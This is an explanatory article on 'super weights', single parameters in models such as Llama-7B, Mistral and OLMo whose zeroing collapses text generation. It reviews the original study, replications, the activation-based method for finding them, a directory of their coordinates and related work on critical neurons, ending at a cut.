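# Super weights: single parameters whose removal destroys a language model's performance

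## What is a super weight?

Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Setting one particular parameter to zero makes the model produce gibberish. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this parameter in a study done at Apple, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, and named it a super weight.

In general, a super weight is a single parameter (or weight) whose removal, alone or together with a handful of others, destroys a model's ability to produce text. The definition has no size threshold. Super weights are large compared with most weights, but Llama-7B has even larger weights whose removal does little harm. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) selected weights by size alone in five other models, set them to zero, and measured no effect.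 They also use the name more loosely, for as many as 8,192 of a model's largest weights at once, whereas Yu and colleagues never found more than six in one model.

### One token's path through the model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nearly all such models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Llama version of the architecture, which strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

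The model first looks up a vector for each token. In Llama-7B, according to Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, this vector has 4,096 coordinates, or channels. It then passes through 32 layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (also known as a feed-forward block). Every block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

`h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))`

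The running vector h is called the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so a value that one block adds to a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative.

RMSNorm is the step that rescales the vector before a block uses it:

`RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖`

Here d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The result always has length √d, which is 64 for Llama-7B. Llama also multiplies each channel by a learned scale, but we can fold that scale into the next matrix. "Pre-norm" means that the block gets the rescaled copy while the stream keeps its original values.

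Under this formula, a single extreme value shrinks the rest of the block's input almost to zero, which matters a great deal for super weights. For example, if a vector has 4,096 values all equal to 0.2, RMSNorm turns each of them into 1. If one value is changed to 2,000, that channel comes out at about 64 and all the others at about 0.006.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Llama-7B has 32 attention heads per layer. Each head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It divides these scores by the square root of the head's width and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted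 by those shares. In many models, a large share goes to the first token regardless of its meaning, which is called an attention sink.

The MLP block handles each token separately. In Llama it has a gated form called SwiGLU:

`MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) * (W_up h))`

Here h is the normalised vector. The matrices W_gate and W_up each expand its 4,096 values into roughly 11,000 intermediate channels. SiLU is a smooth function, x / (1 + e^(−x)), that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The star multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, so each channel's value is a product of two numbers that both depend on the token. W_down, the down-projection, maps these values back to 4,096, which the block adds to the residual stream.

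Super weights usually lie in W_down. If a_k is the value of intermediate channel k, then the block adds this to residual channel j:

`y_j = W_down[j,1]·a_1 + W_down[j,2]·a_2 + ... `

Each entry of the down-projection matrix W_down connects one intermediate channel to one residual channel. The super weight of Llama-7B is at row 3968, column 7003 of W_down in layer 2, counting layers from 0. Zeroing it removes one of roughly 11,000 terms in the sum for channel 3968 and leaves the block's other 4,095 outputs unchanged. The matrix has about 45 million entries and is one of 32 such matrices in the model.

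After the last layer, the model applies RMSNorm once more and multiplies the result by a final matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary token. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. The intact Llama-2-7B, the successor of Llama-7B, has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. That is about the same uncertainty as choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

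A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is 32,000 for the model in *TinyLlama* (2024), a small open model with Llama's design. Perplexity can be even higher if a model is confident in wrong tokens. Perplexities are comparable only on the same text and with the same vocabulary, so the useful figure is how much an intervention changes one model's perplexity.

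Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly when the prompt contains no worked examples. On multiple-choice tests, Touvron and colleagues count the option that the model gives the highest likelihood, usually adjusted for length, as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and SciQ, which have four options per question, and 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande, which have two. It would score close to zero on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Yu and colleagues report an average over these seven tests. Guessing would average about 29%, so a result in the mid-thirties is only slightly better than guessing.

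Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide damage. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model whose free text has degraded badly can still answer correctly when it only has to pick the likeliest of four fixed options. Perplexity measures collapse more directly.

Researchers test what depends on a weight or an activation (a value the model computes while it runs) by changing it and running the model again. Zero-ablation sets it to zero. Mean-ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, which removes its variation between inputs. Both should reduce the model's performance if the activation carries information about the particular text, but only zero-ablation should do so if the network uses the activation as a fixed constant. A weight already has the same value for every input, so zero-ablation is the natural test for weights.

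### From outlier dimensions to single weights

The history starts with BERT, a family of transformers that fill in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that has a learned scale and bias for every channel. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for channels whose scale and bias were both far from average in many layers, then set both to zero for those channels throughout the model.

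RoBERTa, a member of the family, had two such channels, which amounted to 48 weights across 12 layers. Zeroing them raised the loss on masked words from 1.99 to 7.85, which is a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Zeroing 48 weights from randomly chosen other channels left the loss at 2.00. So a transformer could depend on a few dozen weights that one could identify in advance. However, those weights worked as a group, and zeroing them blanked out entire channels in every layer.

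Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that standard 8-bit methods failed on large models because of "outlier features", channels whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In models of about 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers affected every layer and about 75% of token positions but occurred in only six channels. Setting the outlier channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

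They also found that the outliers spread to all layers quite suddenly as models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. The spread looked smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, so model quality may predict it better than parameter count does.

An outlier feature is a whole channel that is large on many tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much rarer "massive activations", which are individual values in the residual stream that are far larger than the values around them and appear in fixed channels on very few tokens. As a working definition, a massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (the residual-stream values of all tokens after a given layer).

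Llama-2-7B has at most four massive activations in any input. They occur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest measured about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Massive activations differ from outlier features. Sun and colleagues applied the earlier criteria for outlier features to Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and found 10 and 25 respectively, none of which shared a channel with a massive activation.

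They then ran both kinds of ablation, at the layer where the massive activations first appear.

| Intervention on the massive activations | Llama-2-7B, WikiText perplexity | Llama-2-13B, WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm. So the models depend on these values being present, but not on their varying with the input. The values therefore act like a bias term, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. The experiments did not show where the values came from.

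Following work on channels in 2021 and on a few massive activations in early 2024, Yu and colleagues traced the massive activations to individual weights. They call the massive activation a "super activation", and it shrank drastically when they zeroed the super weight of Llama-7B. The coordinates they list also fit the earlier findings. For Llama-2-7B, they list a super weight in row 2533 of an early down-projection. This weight feeds channel 2533, one of the two channels that Sun and colleagues had already identified. The list has no entry for the other channel, 1415.

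### Why the result surprised people

Neural networks usually still work after losing a large share of their weights. Engineers rely on this when they prune a model, setting many of its weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computation. The method in *SparseGPT* (2023) removes 50 to 60% of the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, two models with more than 170 billion parameters each, in a single pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy.

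Llama-7B is robust in this sense. When Wanda, the pruning method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), zeroes half of the model's weights, more than three billion parameters, WikiText perplexity rises only from about 5.7 to 7.26. Even the crudest approach, deleting the smallest half of the weights, gives a perplexity of 17.29.

There is a limit to how many weights the pruning method Wanda can remove without badly damaging a model. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 90% of Llama-2-7B's weights with Wanda raises its perplexity to 6,477. The paper's own method, which prunes in stages and trains a small set of adjustments between stages, reaches 20.98 at the same 90%.

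None of this strictly contradicts the existence of super weights, because pruning methods delete weights that look unimportant. A method that deletes the smallest weights first will leave a weight as large as a super weight in place. Llama-7B's ability to lose billions of parameters selected by pruning is therefore little evidence of what would happen after removing the parameter that matters most.

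Researchers also knew that some weights matter far more than others. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier work had found that these essential outliers could make up as little as 0.01% of a model's weights. In Llama-7B that would be about 670,000 parameters, so many that losing any one of them would seem negligible. But Yu and colleagues found that removing the super weight did far more damage than removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights together.

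## What happens when a super weight is set to zero?

Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "My favorite condiment is". The intact model continued with "mustard" and a sentence about loving the taste. After they set the super weight to zero, the model produced a short string of punctuation marks, Greek letters and a Chinese character.

They then compared the original model with two altered copies. One lacked only the super weight, and the other kept it but lacked the 7,000 largest of the remaining weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. They measured each model's perplexity on WikiText-2 and on C4, a large collection of web text, and its accuracy on the seven zero-shot tasks.

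| Llama-7B | Uniform guessing | Original | Without the super weight | Without 7,000 other large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 32,000 | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| C4 perplexity | 32,000 | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 |
| ARC-Easy, % correct | 25 | 75.3 | 39.6 | 74.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.8 | 19.8 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 56.4 |
| SciQ | 25 | 94.6 | 39.4 | 94.4 |
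| PIQA | 50 | 78.7 | 59.9 | 78.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 69.1 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 73.5 | 0.5 | 69.9 |
| Average of the seven tasks | about 29 | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 |

Removing the super weight raised the average loss per token on WikiText-2 by about 5.4, more than 70 times the increase of about 0.07 from removing the 7,000 other large weights together.

The control rules out the simplest explanation, that a model needs all of its largest weights. But it only covered large weights, so some smaller weight could be as important as the super weight.

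According to the paper's abstract, perplexity rises by three orders of magnitude. That is too high for Llama-7B, whose perplexity rose 214-fold on WikiText-2 and 108-fold on C4, a little over two orders of magnitude. In some other models, perplexity rose more than a thousandfold.

### How bad is a perplexity of 1,211?

The damaged model still predicts text much better than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of 32,000, the size of Llama-7B's vocabulary.

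The inverse of the perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token. It is about 18% for the intact model, 0.08% for the damaged one and 0.003% for uniform guessing, so the damaged model gives the correct token about 26 times as much probability as a uniform guesser would.

The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, is 1.7 for the intact Llama-7B, 7.1 for the damaged model and 10.4 for uniform guessing. On this scale, removing one weight took the model about 60% of the way from its normal performance to uniform guessing.

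A perplexity far above the vocabulary size is a sign that the model is confident in wrong tokens, which is worse than guessing uniformly. For example, if a model gives 99.9999% of the probability to one wrong token at every position, the correct token gets at most one part in a million, so the perplexity is at least a million, whatever the vocabulary size.

### Did accuracy fall to guessing?

Average zero-shot accuracy fell to 35.1%, compared with about 29% for guessing. The abstract overstates the drop by reporting that accuracy fell to guessing, and the introduction overstates it further by saying the average "effectively" dropped to zero.

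Only the LAMBADA score fell to roughly zero, which is also the score expected from guessing. The model kept about a third of its original lead over chance on PIQA, slightly less on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande, and about a fifth on SciQ and HellaSwag. It scored below chance on ARC-Challenge, which can happen if the wording of the wrong answers makes them systematically more likely than the right ones.

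The remaining lead over chance is too large to be luck. WinoGrande has 1,267 test questions, according to Subramanian and colleagues, and coin-flip guessing would reach 56% less than once in 10,000 attempts. But the lead may not reflect much understanding, because surface cues, such as how common an answer's words are, can also raise a score above chance.

When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weights of two larger Llama models, Llama-13B and Llama-30B, their average accuracy fell to around 30%, about what guessing would give.

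### The shift towards common words

Yu and colleagues averaged the damaged model's next-token probabilities over 500 prompts from LAMBADA and found that probability had shifted towards stopwords. These are very common words with little meaning of their own, such as "the" and "a", though Yu and colleagues also count punctuation marks. In Llama-7B, "the" became about twice as likely, the full stop about five times as likely and the comma about ten times as likely.

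The same thing happened in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B and in Mistral's Mistral-7B. Across the models, stopwords typically became two to five times as likely, while other words lost half to two thirds of their probability, and sometimes more.

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" as the next token with a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight set to zero, the most likely token was "the", at 9.0%.

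The paper's introduction describes this as a shift of almost all the probability to stopwords, which is a stronger claim than its data support. In the averages for the damaged Llama-7B, no single token had much more than 8%. So the predictions became more uncertain overall and also favored common words more.

This helps explain why damaged models produce different kinds of nonsense. If the most likely token has a probability of 9%, a program that samples tokens according to their probabilities will pick a different one 91% of the time, and the text will look like scattered fragments. A program that always picks the most likely token will tend to repeat common words.

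*Superweight Surgery*, a blog post, reports an informal experiment in which zeroing one of OLMo-1B's two published super weights raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. Given "The capital of Canada is", the damaged model soon got stuck repeating "of". Asked which country Tokyo is in, it placed the city in the ocean and then repeated "the".

A similar bias would appear in a predictor that ignored context and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. It would favour "the" and commas everywhere, but it would still beat uniform guessing because some tokens are much more common than others. The damaged Llama-7B now behaves more like this predictor, although its scores on several tasks suggest that it still makes some use of context.

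The shift also explains why performance fell most on LAMBADA. The missing word is usually a name or other noun, and the model must rank it first out of the whole vocabulary, so it fails whenever a stopword ranks higher.

PIQA only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two given texts. If every content word drops to a third of its former probability, two texts with the same number of content words become less likely by the same factor, so the model still picks the same one.

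### Halving or tripling the weight

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and repeated the accuracy tests. Llama-7B's average accuracy stayed within roughly a point of normal for factors between 0.5 and 3. So the weight has to be large, but its exact value matters little.

RMSNorm may be the reason. In the earlier example, it would scale a value of 1,000 to about 64, just as it did the value of 2,000, because the value would still account for nearly all of the vector's length. If later layers rely mainly on the normalised spike, halving the original value would barely affect them.

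Yu and colleagues also report that a slightly larger super weight improves the model:

| Average accuracy on the seven tasks | Original weight | Best scaling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12 | 70.51 |
| Llama-13B | 72.39 | 72.49 |
| Llama-30B | 75.27 | 75.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05 | 74.09 |

This is weak evidence that scaling a super weight improves accuracy. Each model's scaling factor was the one with the highest average score on these same tests, so some gain was likely even if scaling only changed a few answers at random. The largest gain on a single task in Llama-7B was 1.1 points on WinoGrande, or 14 of 1,267 questions. But WinoGrande and LAMBADA scores improved in all four models, so there may be a small real effect. Testing the chosen factors on new questions would show whether the effect is real.

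### The same removal in five models

In July 2026, a separate group at Amazon Web Services, Subramanian and colleagues, published a replication. They zeroed super weights in five models, using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues. The models include OLMo, Mistral-7B, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy, % | WinoGrande, % |
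|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |

Perplexity worsened sharply in all five models, and in four of them accuracy fell to chance or close to it. The effect therefore extends beyond Llama-7B and Apple's setup. Mistral-7B is the most striking case, because removing a single weight reduced both accuracy scores to chance.

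It isn't fully clear how the replication chose which weights to remove. Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo-7B, but the replication zeroed only two. Its methods section describes choosing the OLMo weights by size, while its results table cites the published coordinates. Llama-3-8B is missing from both the original paper's list and the one in Apple's *The Super Weight*, a web summary of the research, so the replication may have taken that model's coordinates from the code that Yu and colleagues released. These gaps make the experiment harder to repeat exactly, but they don't cast doubt on the collapse itself.

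The infinite perplexities show severe damage, but they can't be used to rank Mistral-7B against Llama-3-8B. A softmax never produces a probability of zero in exact arithmetic, so an infinite perplexity means that the calculation went outside the range of the computer's number format. A single correct token whose probability rounds to zero is enough to cause this.

It is probably a coincidence that OLMo-1B's perplexity of 47,951 is close to what uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give, because the replication seems to have measured perplexity per word instead of per token.

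Subramanian and colleagues report higher perplexities on WikiText-2 than Yu and colleagues do for the same intact models: 13.09 versus 10.12 for OLMo-1B, 9.59 versus 7.51 for OLMo-7B, and 8.08 versus 5.25 for Mistral-7B. It would explain the gap if Subramanian and colleagues measured perplexity per word rather than per token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that lm-eval, a widely used testing program, reports perplexity per word so that people can compare models with different tokenizers.

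Many words consist of more than one token, and the losses of a word's tokens add up. So the two kinds of perplexity are related by

`ln(perplexity per word) = (tokens per word) · ln(perplexity per token)`

If this alone explains the difference between the two studies, the intact OLMo-1B figures imply about 1.11 tokens per word and the OLMo-7B figures about 1.12. The two models split text into tokens in the same way, so the close match gives this explanation some support.

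With this ratio, 47,951 per word corresponds to roughly 16,000 per token, or about a third of the vocabulary size. Uniform guessing would score about 170,000 per word. So the damaged OLMo-1B is probably still about three times better than uniform guessing, though much closer to it than the damaged Llama-7B is. This estimate is rough because the two groups may also have given the models different amounts of context.

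### Why OLMo-7B still answers questions

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, more than OLMo-1B's, yet it still answered 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly. It kept nearly three quarters of its original margin above chance accuracy on ARC-Easy and about 70% on WinoGrande.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. The model just has to rank four fixed answers, so only the differences between their losses matter.

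Suppose the intact model's loss is 2 on the correct answer and 4, 5 and 6 on the other three. A 4,400-fold rise in perplexity adds about 8.4 to a loss. If the damage adds this much to every answer, the losses become 10.4, 12.4, 13.4 and 14.4. The model now gives all four answers very low probabilities, but it still chooses the correct one because that has the lowest loss. The choice changes only if the damage raises the correct answer's loss more than another answer's, by enough to close the gap between them.

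Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, saw a similar split in a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. Without three of its weights, the model answered a question about what to order at a restaurant mostly with asterisks. But it still scored better than guessing would on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Wesel's test compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and the correct letter can be the most likely of the four even if all of them are improbable.

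This explains how accuracy can survive when perplexity gets much worse, but not why it survived only in OLMo-7B when the other four models were evaluated on the same test. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that OLMo-7B's greater capacity protected it. That may fit the comparison with OLMo-1B, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large as OLMo-7B, and their accuracy fell to chance.

A better explanation may be that the replication removed too few weights. All four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B lie in row 269 of their down-projections, so they write to the same channel of the residual stream. The replication left at least two of them in place, and these could still supply part of the massive activation. Zeroing all four and repeating the ARC-Easy test would show whether OLMo-7B is more robust than the other models.

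## How are super weights found, and which models have them?

Zeroing each of Llama-7B's 6.7 billion parameters in turn would take 6.7 billion tests. Yu and colleagues avoid this by finding the massive activation first and then working out which weight created it. This takes one short prompt and a few runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the prompt. For every layer, record the values that enter the down-projection and the values that leave it.
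2. In each layer, note the input and the output with the largest magnitude, and which channel each one is in.
3. Look for a layer in which both are far larger than in most other layers.
4. Take the entry of that layer's down-projection whose row is the output channel and whose column is the input channel. This is the candidate super weight.
5. Set it to zero and run the model again. If a large spike remains, go back to step 2. Stop when the largest activations have shrunk drastically.

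In Llama-7B, the input spikes only in layer 2, in channel 7003, and that layer's output spikes in channel 3968. Together, these channels give the super weight's position, [3968, 7003]. The coordinates are in row, column order, although one caption in the paper swaps the two words. The matrix has only 4,096 rows, so 7003 must be the column.

### Why two spikes point to one weight

For a text of several tokens, the down-projection computes

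`Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk`

This is the same sum as before, with an index i added for the token. X_ik is the input in intermediate channel k, and Y_ij is the output in residual channel j. If X_ik and W_jk are both far larger than the values around them, their product dwarfs the rest of the sum:

`Y_ij ≈ X_ik · W_jk`

The output spike gives j and the input spike gives k, so together they identify the weight.

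Here is a small example with invented numbers, in which a down-projection with four inputs and three outputs processes one token.

| | Input 1: 0.5 | Input 2: −1 | Input 3: 400 | Input 4: 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in row 1 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.08 |
| Weights in row 2 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 600.00 |
| Weights in row 3 | 2.5 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −6.72 |

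The largest input is in channel 3 and the largest output is in channel 2, so the candidate is the weight in row 2, column 3, which is 1.5. It contributes 600 to the output, and the other three weights in its row contribute a total of −0.005, so zeroing it removes almost the entire output. The 2.5 in row 3 is a larger weight, but it multiplies an input of only 0.5, so zeroing it changes the third output only from −6.72 to −7.97.

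Both spikes are needed to identify a super weight. A large output can be the sum of many moderate products, with no single weight responsible, and a large input may be multiplied only by small weights, as in rows 1 and 3. The two spikes must also occur on the same token, because the formula never combines values from different tokens.

The search needs several rounds when more than one weight contributes to the same spike. Llama-13B, for example, has two super weights in the same row of the same matrix. The largest input reveals one of them, and the other can be found once the first is set to zero.

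Yu and colleagues don't specify how large a spike must be, but according to Wesel, their released code flags a layer when an input and an output of its down-projection both exceed 50. A weight found this way is only a candidate until zeroing it makes the model collapse. When Wesel ran the search on mixture-of-experts models, some spikes occurred only with the demonstration prompt, and zeroing most of the candidates did no harm.

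The search can also miss important weights, because it only examines down-projections and only finds weights that produce a spike almost by themselves. If it finds no candidate, the model could still depend on a weight in another matrix, or on several moderate weights that together produce a massive activation.

### The published directory

Yu and colleagues list 21 super weights in nine models.

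| Model | Number | Position in the down-projection [row, column] |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | layer 2: [3968, 7003] |
| Llama-13B | 2 | layer 2: [2231, 2278], [2231, 6939] |
| Llama-30B | 3 | layer 3: [5633, 12817], [5633, 17439]; layer 10: [5633, 14386] |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | layer 1: [2533, 7890] |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | layer 3: [4743, 7678] |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | layer 1: [2070, 7310] |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | layer 1: [1764, 1710], [1764, 8041] |
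| OLMo-7B | 4 | layer 1: [269, 7467]; layer 2: [269, 8275]; layer 7: [269, 453]; layer 24: [269, 2300] |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | layer 2: rows 525, 1113 and 1693 of column 808; layer 4: the same rows of column 2723 |

In every model except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights are in the same row, so they write to the same residual channel. Phi-3-mini has six super weights, the most of any model. They connect each of two intermediate channels, one in layer 2 and one in layer 4, to the same three residual channels.

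Eighteen of the 21 weights are in layers 1 to 4. Yu and colleagues write in their introduction that the super weight is always in an early layer, but OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32. Apple's web summary uses "typically" instead, which is more accurate. The coordinates alone don't show what the weight in layer 24 does. The search finds large magnitudes regardless of sign, so it would flag a weight that cancels a massive activation as well as one that creates it.

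The directory also gives no information on how much damage each weight does alone in the models that have several.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat as in the base models. Someone who knows a super weight's position in a base model can therefore try the same position in its tuned versions.

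### Does the result depend on the prompt?

A single prompt is weak evidence of how a model generally behaves, so Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples from WikiText-2. For each sample, they recorded which weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in the down-projections.

In OLMo-1B, nine positions came up in all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent came up in 633, and 58 different positions came up at least once. The set hardly changed after about the first 100 samples. Any one of these texts would have revealed all nine, though probably along with a few others that depend on the text.

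Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the same positions are critical across inputs, but their test measured only how regularly a spike appears, not what happens without it. The nine positions range from layer 1 to layer 12. The directory lists two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, and zeroing those two is enough to make the model collapse. At least seven of the nine are therefore missing from the directory, and removing them may be harmless, since the experiment didn't zero them one at a time. All the samples came from Wikipedia, so the test covers different topics but not, say, program code or conversation.

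### Why size alone fails

Looking for the largest weights would be simpler still, because it doesn't require running the model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on five models newer than most of those in the directory: Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three of Meta's Llama models (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). They zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each model.

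Perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places in four of the models and fell from 24.08 to 24.04 in Gemma. Accuracy on ARC-Easy and WinoGrande stayed within half a point of normal. The weights weren't small compared with those in other models either. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

The invented example above shows how this can happen. A weight contributes its value times its input, but ranking weights by size ignores the input.

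The abstract draws a stronger conclusion, that the collapse does not happen in all language models. The experiment can't support this, because Subramanian and colleagues never ran the activation search on these five models. They tested only two of the billions of weights in each. Choosing weights by size would have missed the super weight of Llama-7B, which is smaller than several of that model's other weights. In their appendix, they limit the claim to super weights identified by size.

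The five negative results are strong evidence that size is a poor way to search for super weights, but they are very weak evidence that the five models have none. The activation search would be easy to run on all five, since they are openly available and none has more than about nine billion parameters.

### Critical neurons in 21 models

A different kind of search did find extreme fragility in three of these models, or in instruction-tuned versions of them. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage method to look for "critical neurons", the smallest set of internal values whose removal makes a model collapse.

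In the first stage, they take a 30-token text from Wikipedia and add random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens. They do this 100 times and measure how much each neuron's value changes on average:

`Imp(s) = average of |clean value of s − noisy value of s|`

This gives a ranking of all neurons. In the second stage, they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. They stop when

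`log10(perplexity after masking / original perplexity) ≥ 1`

which means that perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

All 21 models reached this threshold after between 3 and 45 neurons, and 12 of them needed five or fewer. The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. This selection shows how much the results vary:

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 → 6 × 10²¹ |
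| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 → 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 → 1,580,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4 | 13.36 → 379,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 → 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.37 → 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 → 101 |

The perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the abstract attributes it to a model with 72 billion parameters. That model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, a little over three orders of magnitude.

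Most critical neurons are in the down-projections of the first or last few layers. In three small models, Qin and colleagues also masked the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in the attention blocks, and perplexity never rose above 110. Masking 1,000 neurons in the other two MLP matrices raised perplexity to 43, 307 and 498 in the three models. This damage was serious, but masking three or four neurons in the down-projections of the same models did far more.

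The choice of text made no difference as long as it had at least 10 tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 16 texts in five languages all led to the same three neurons.

Further training did not move these neurons, just as it does not move super weights. Disabling the three neurons found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also broke the base model, Qwen2.5-72B, raising its perplexity from 5.50 to 51,351. Disabling the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also broke Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B.

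The newest dense models (those without separate experts) in the study are the DeepSeek-R1 distillations from 2025. DeepSeek made these by further training existing Qwen2.5 and Llama models, so all 21 models were originally pretrained in 2024 or earlier. The study therefore does not show whether dense models with more recent pretraining are equally fragile.

### What counts as a neuron?

A neuron in a transformer usually means one intermediate channel of an MLP block. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 such channels each, or about 2.4 million in total. Yet Qin and colleagues say the model has more than 1.1 billion neurons, and they define a neuron only as a layer and an index.

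Adding up the output channels of every matrix in the attention and MLP blocks, plus the outputs of the SiLU function, gives about 9.2 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Their published rate implies a total of about 1.15 billion neurons, which is about 125 times as large. The ratio is about 122 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and about 115 for Gemma-7B. The most likely explanation is that they counted each channel once per token position, so that one channel on 125 tokens counts as 125 neurons. The ratio would then vary a little because the models split text into tokens differently. This is only an inference, and it fits poorly with the 30-token text they describe.

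If it is right, "three out of 1.1 billion" makes the critical set sound rarer than it is, and "three out of roughly nine million channels" would be fairer.

More importantly, a critical neuron in a down-projection is then an output of the matrix, Y_ij in the formula above. Masking it removes the whole sum, while zeroing a super weight removes only one product in the sum. In Qwen2.5-72B, masking one output channel on every token is equivalent to zeroing a full row of 29,568 weights. So the study shows that these models depend on a few output values, which doesn't establish that they depend on a few weights. Each value could come mostly from one weight, and the activation search would reveal whether it does.

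The critical neurons may simply be massive activations, though one result seems to count against this. In three models with 70 billion or more parameters, Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation size, which should put massive activations at the top. Masking up to 1,000 neurons in this order raised perplexity only modestly. But this result may depend on how they averaged the activations, because a value that is enormous on one token can look ordinary when averaged over many.

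### Collapse at the last neuron

In two of the models, Qin and colleagues tested every possible subset of the four critical neurons.

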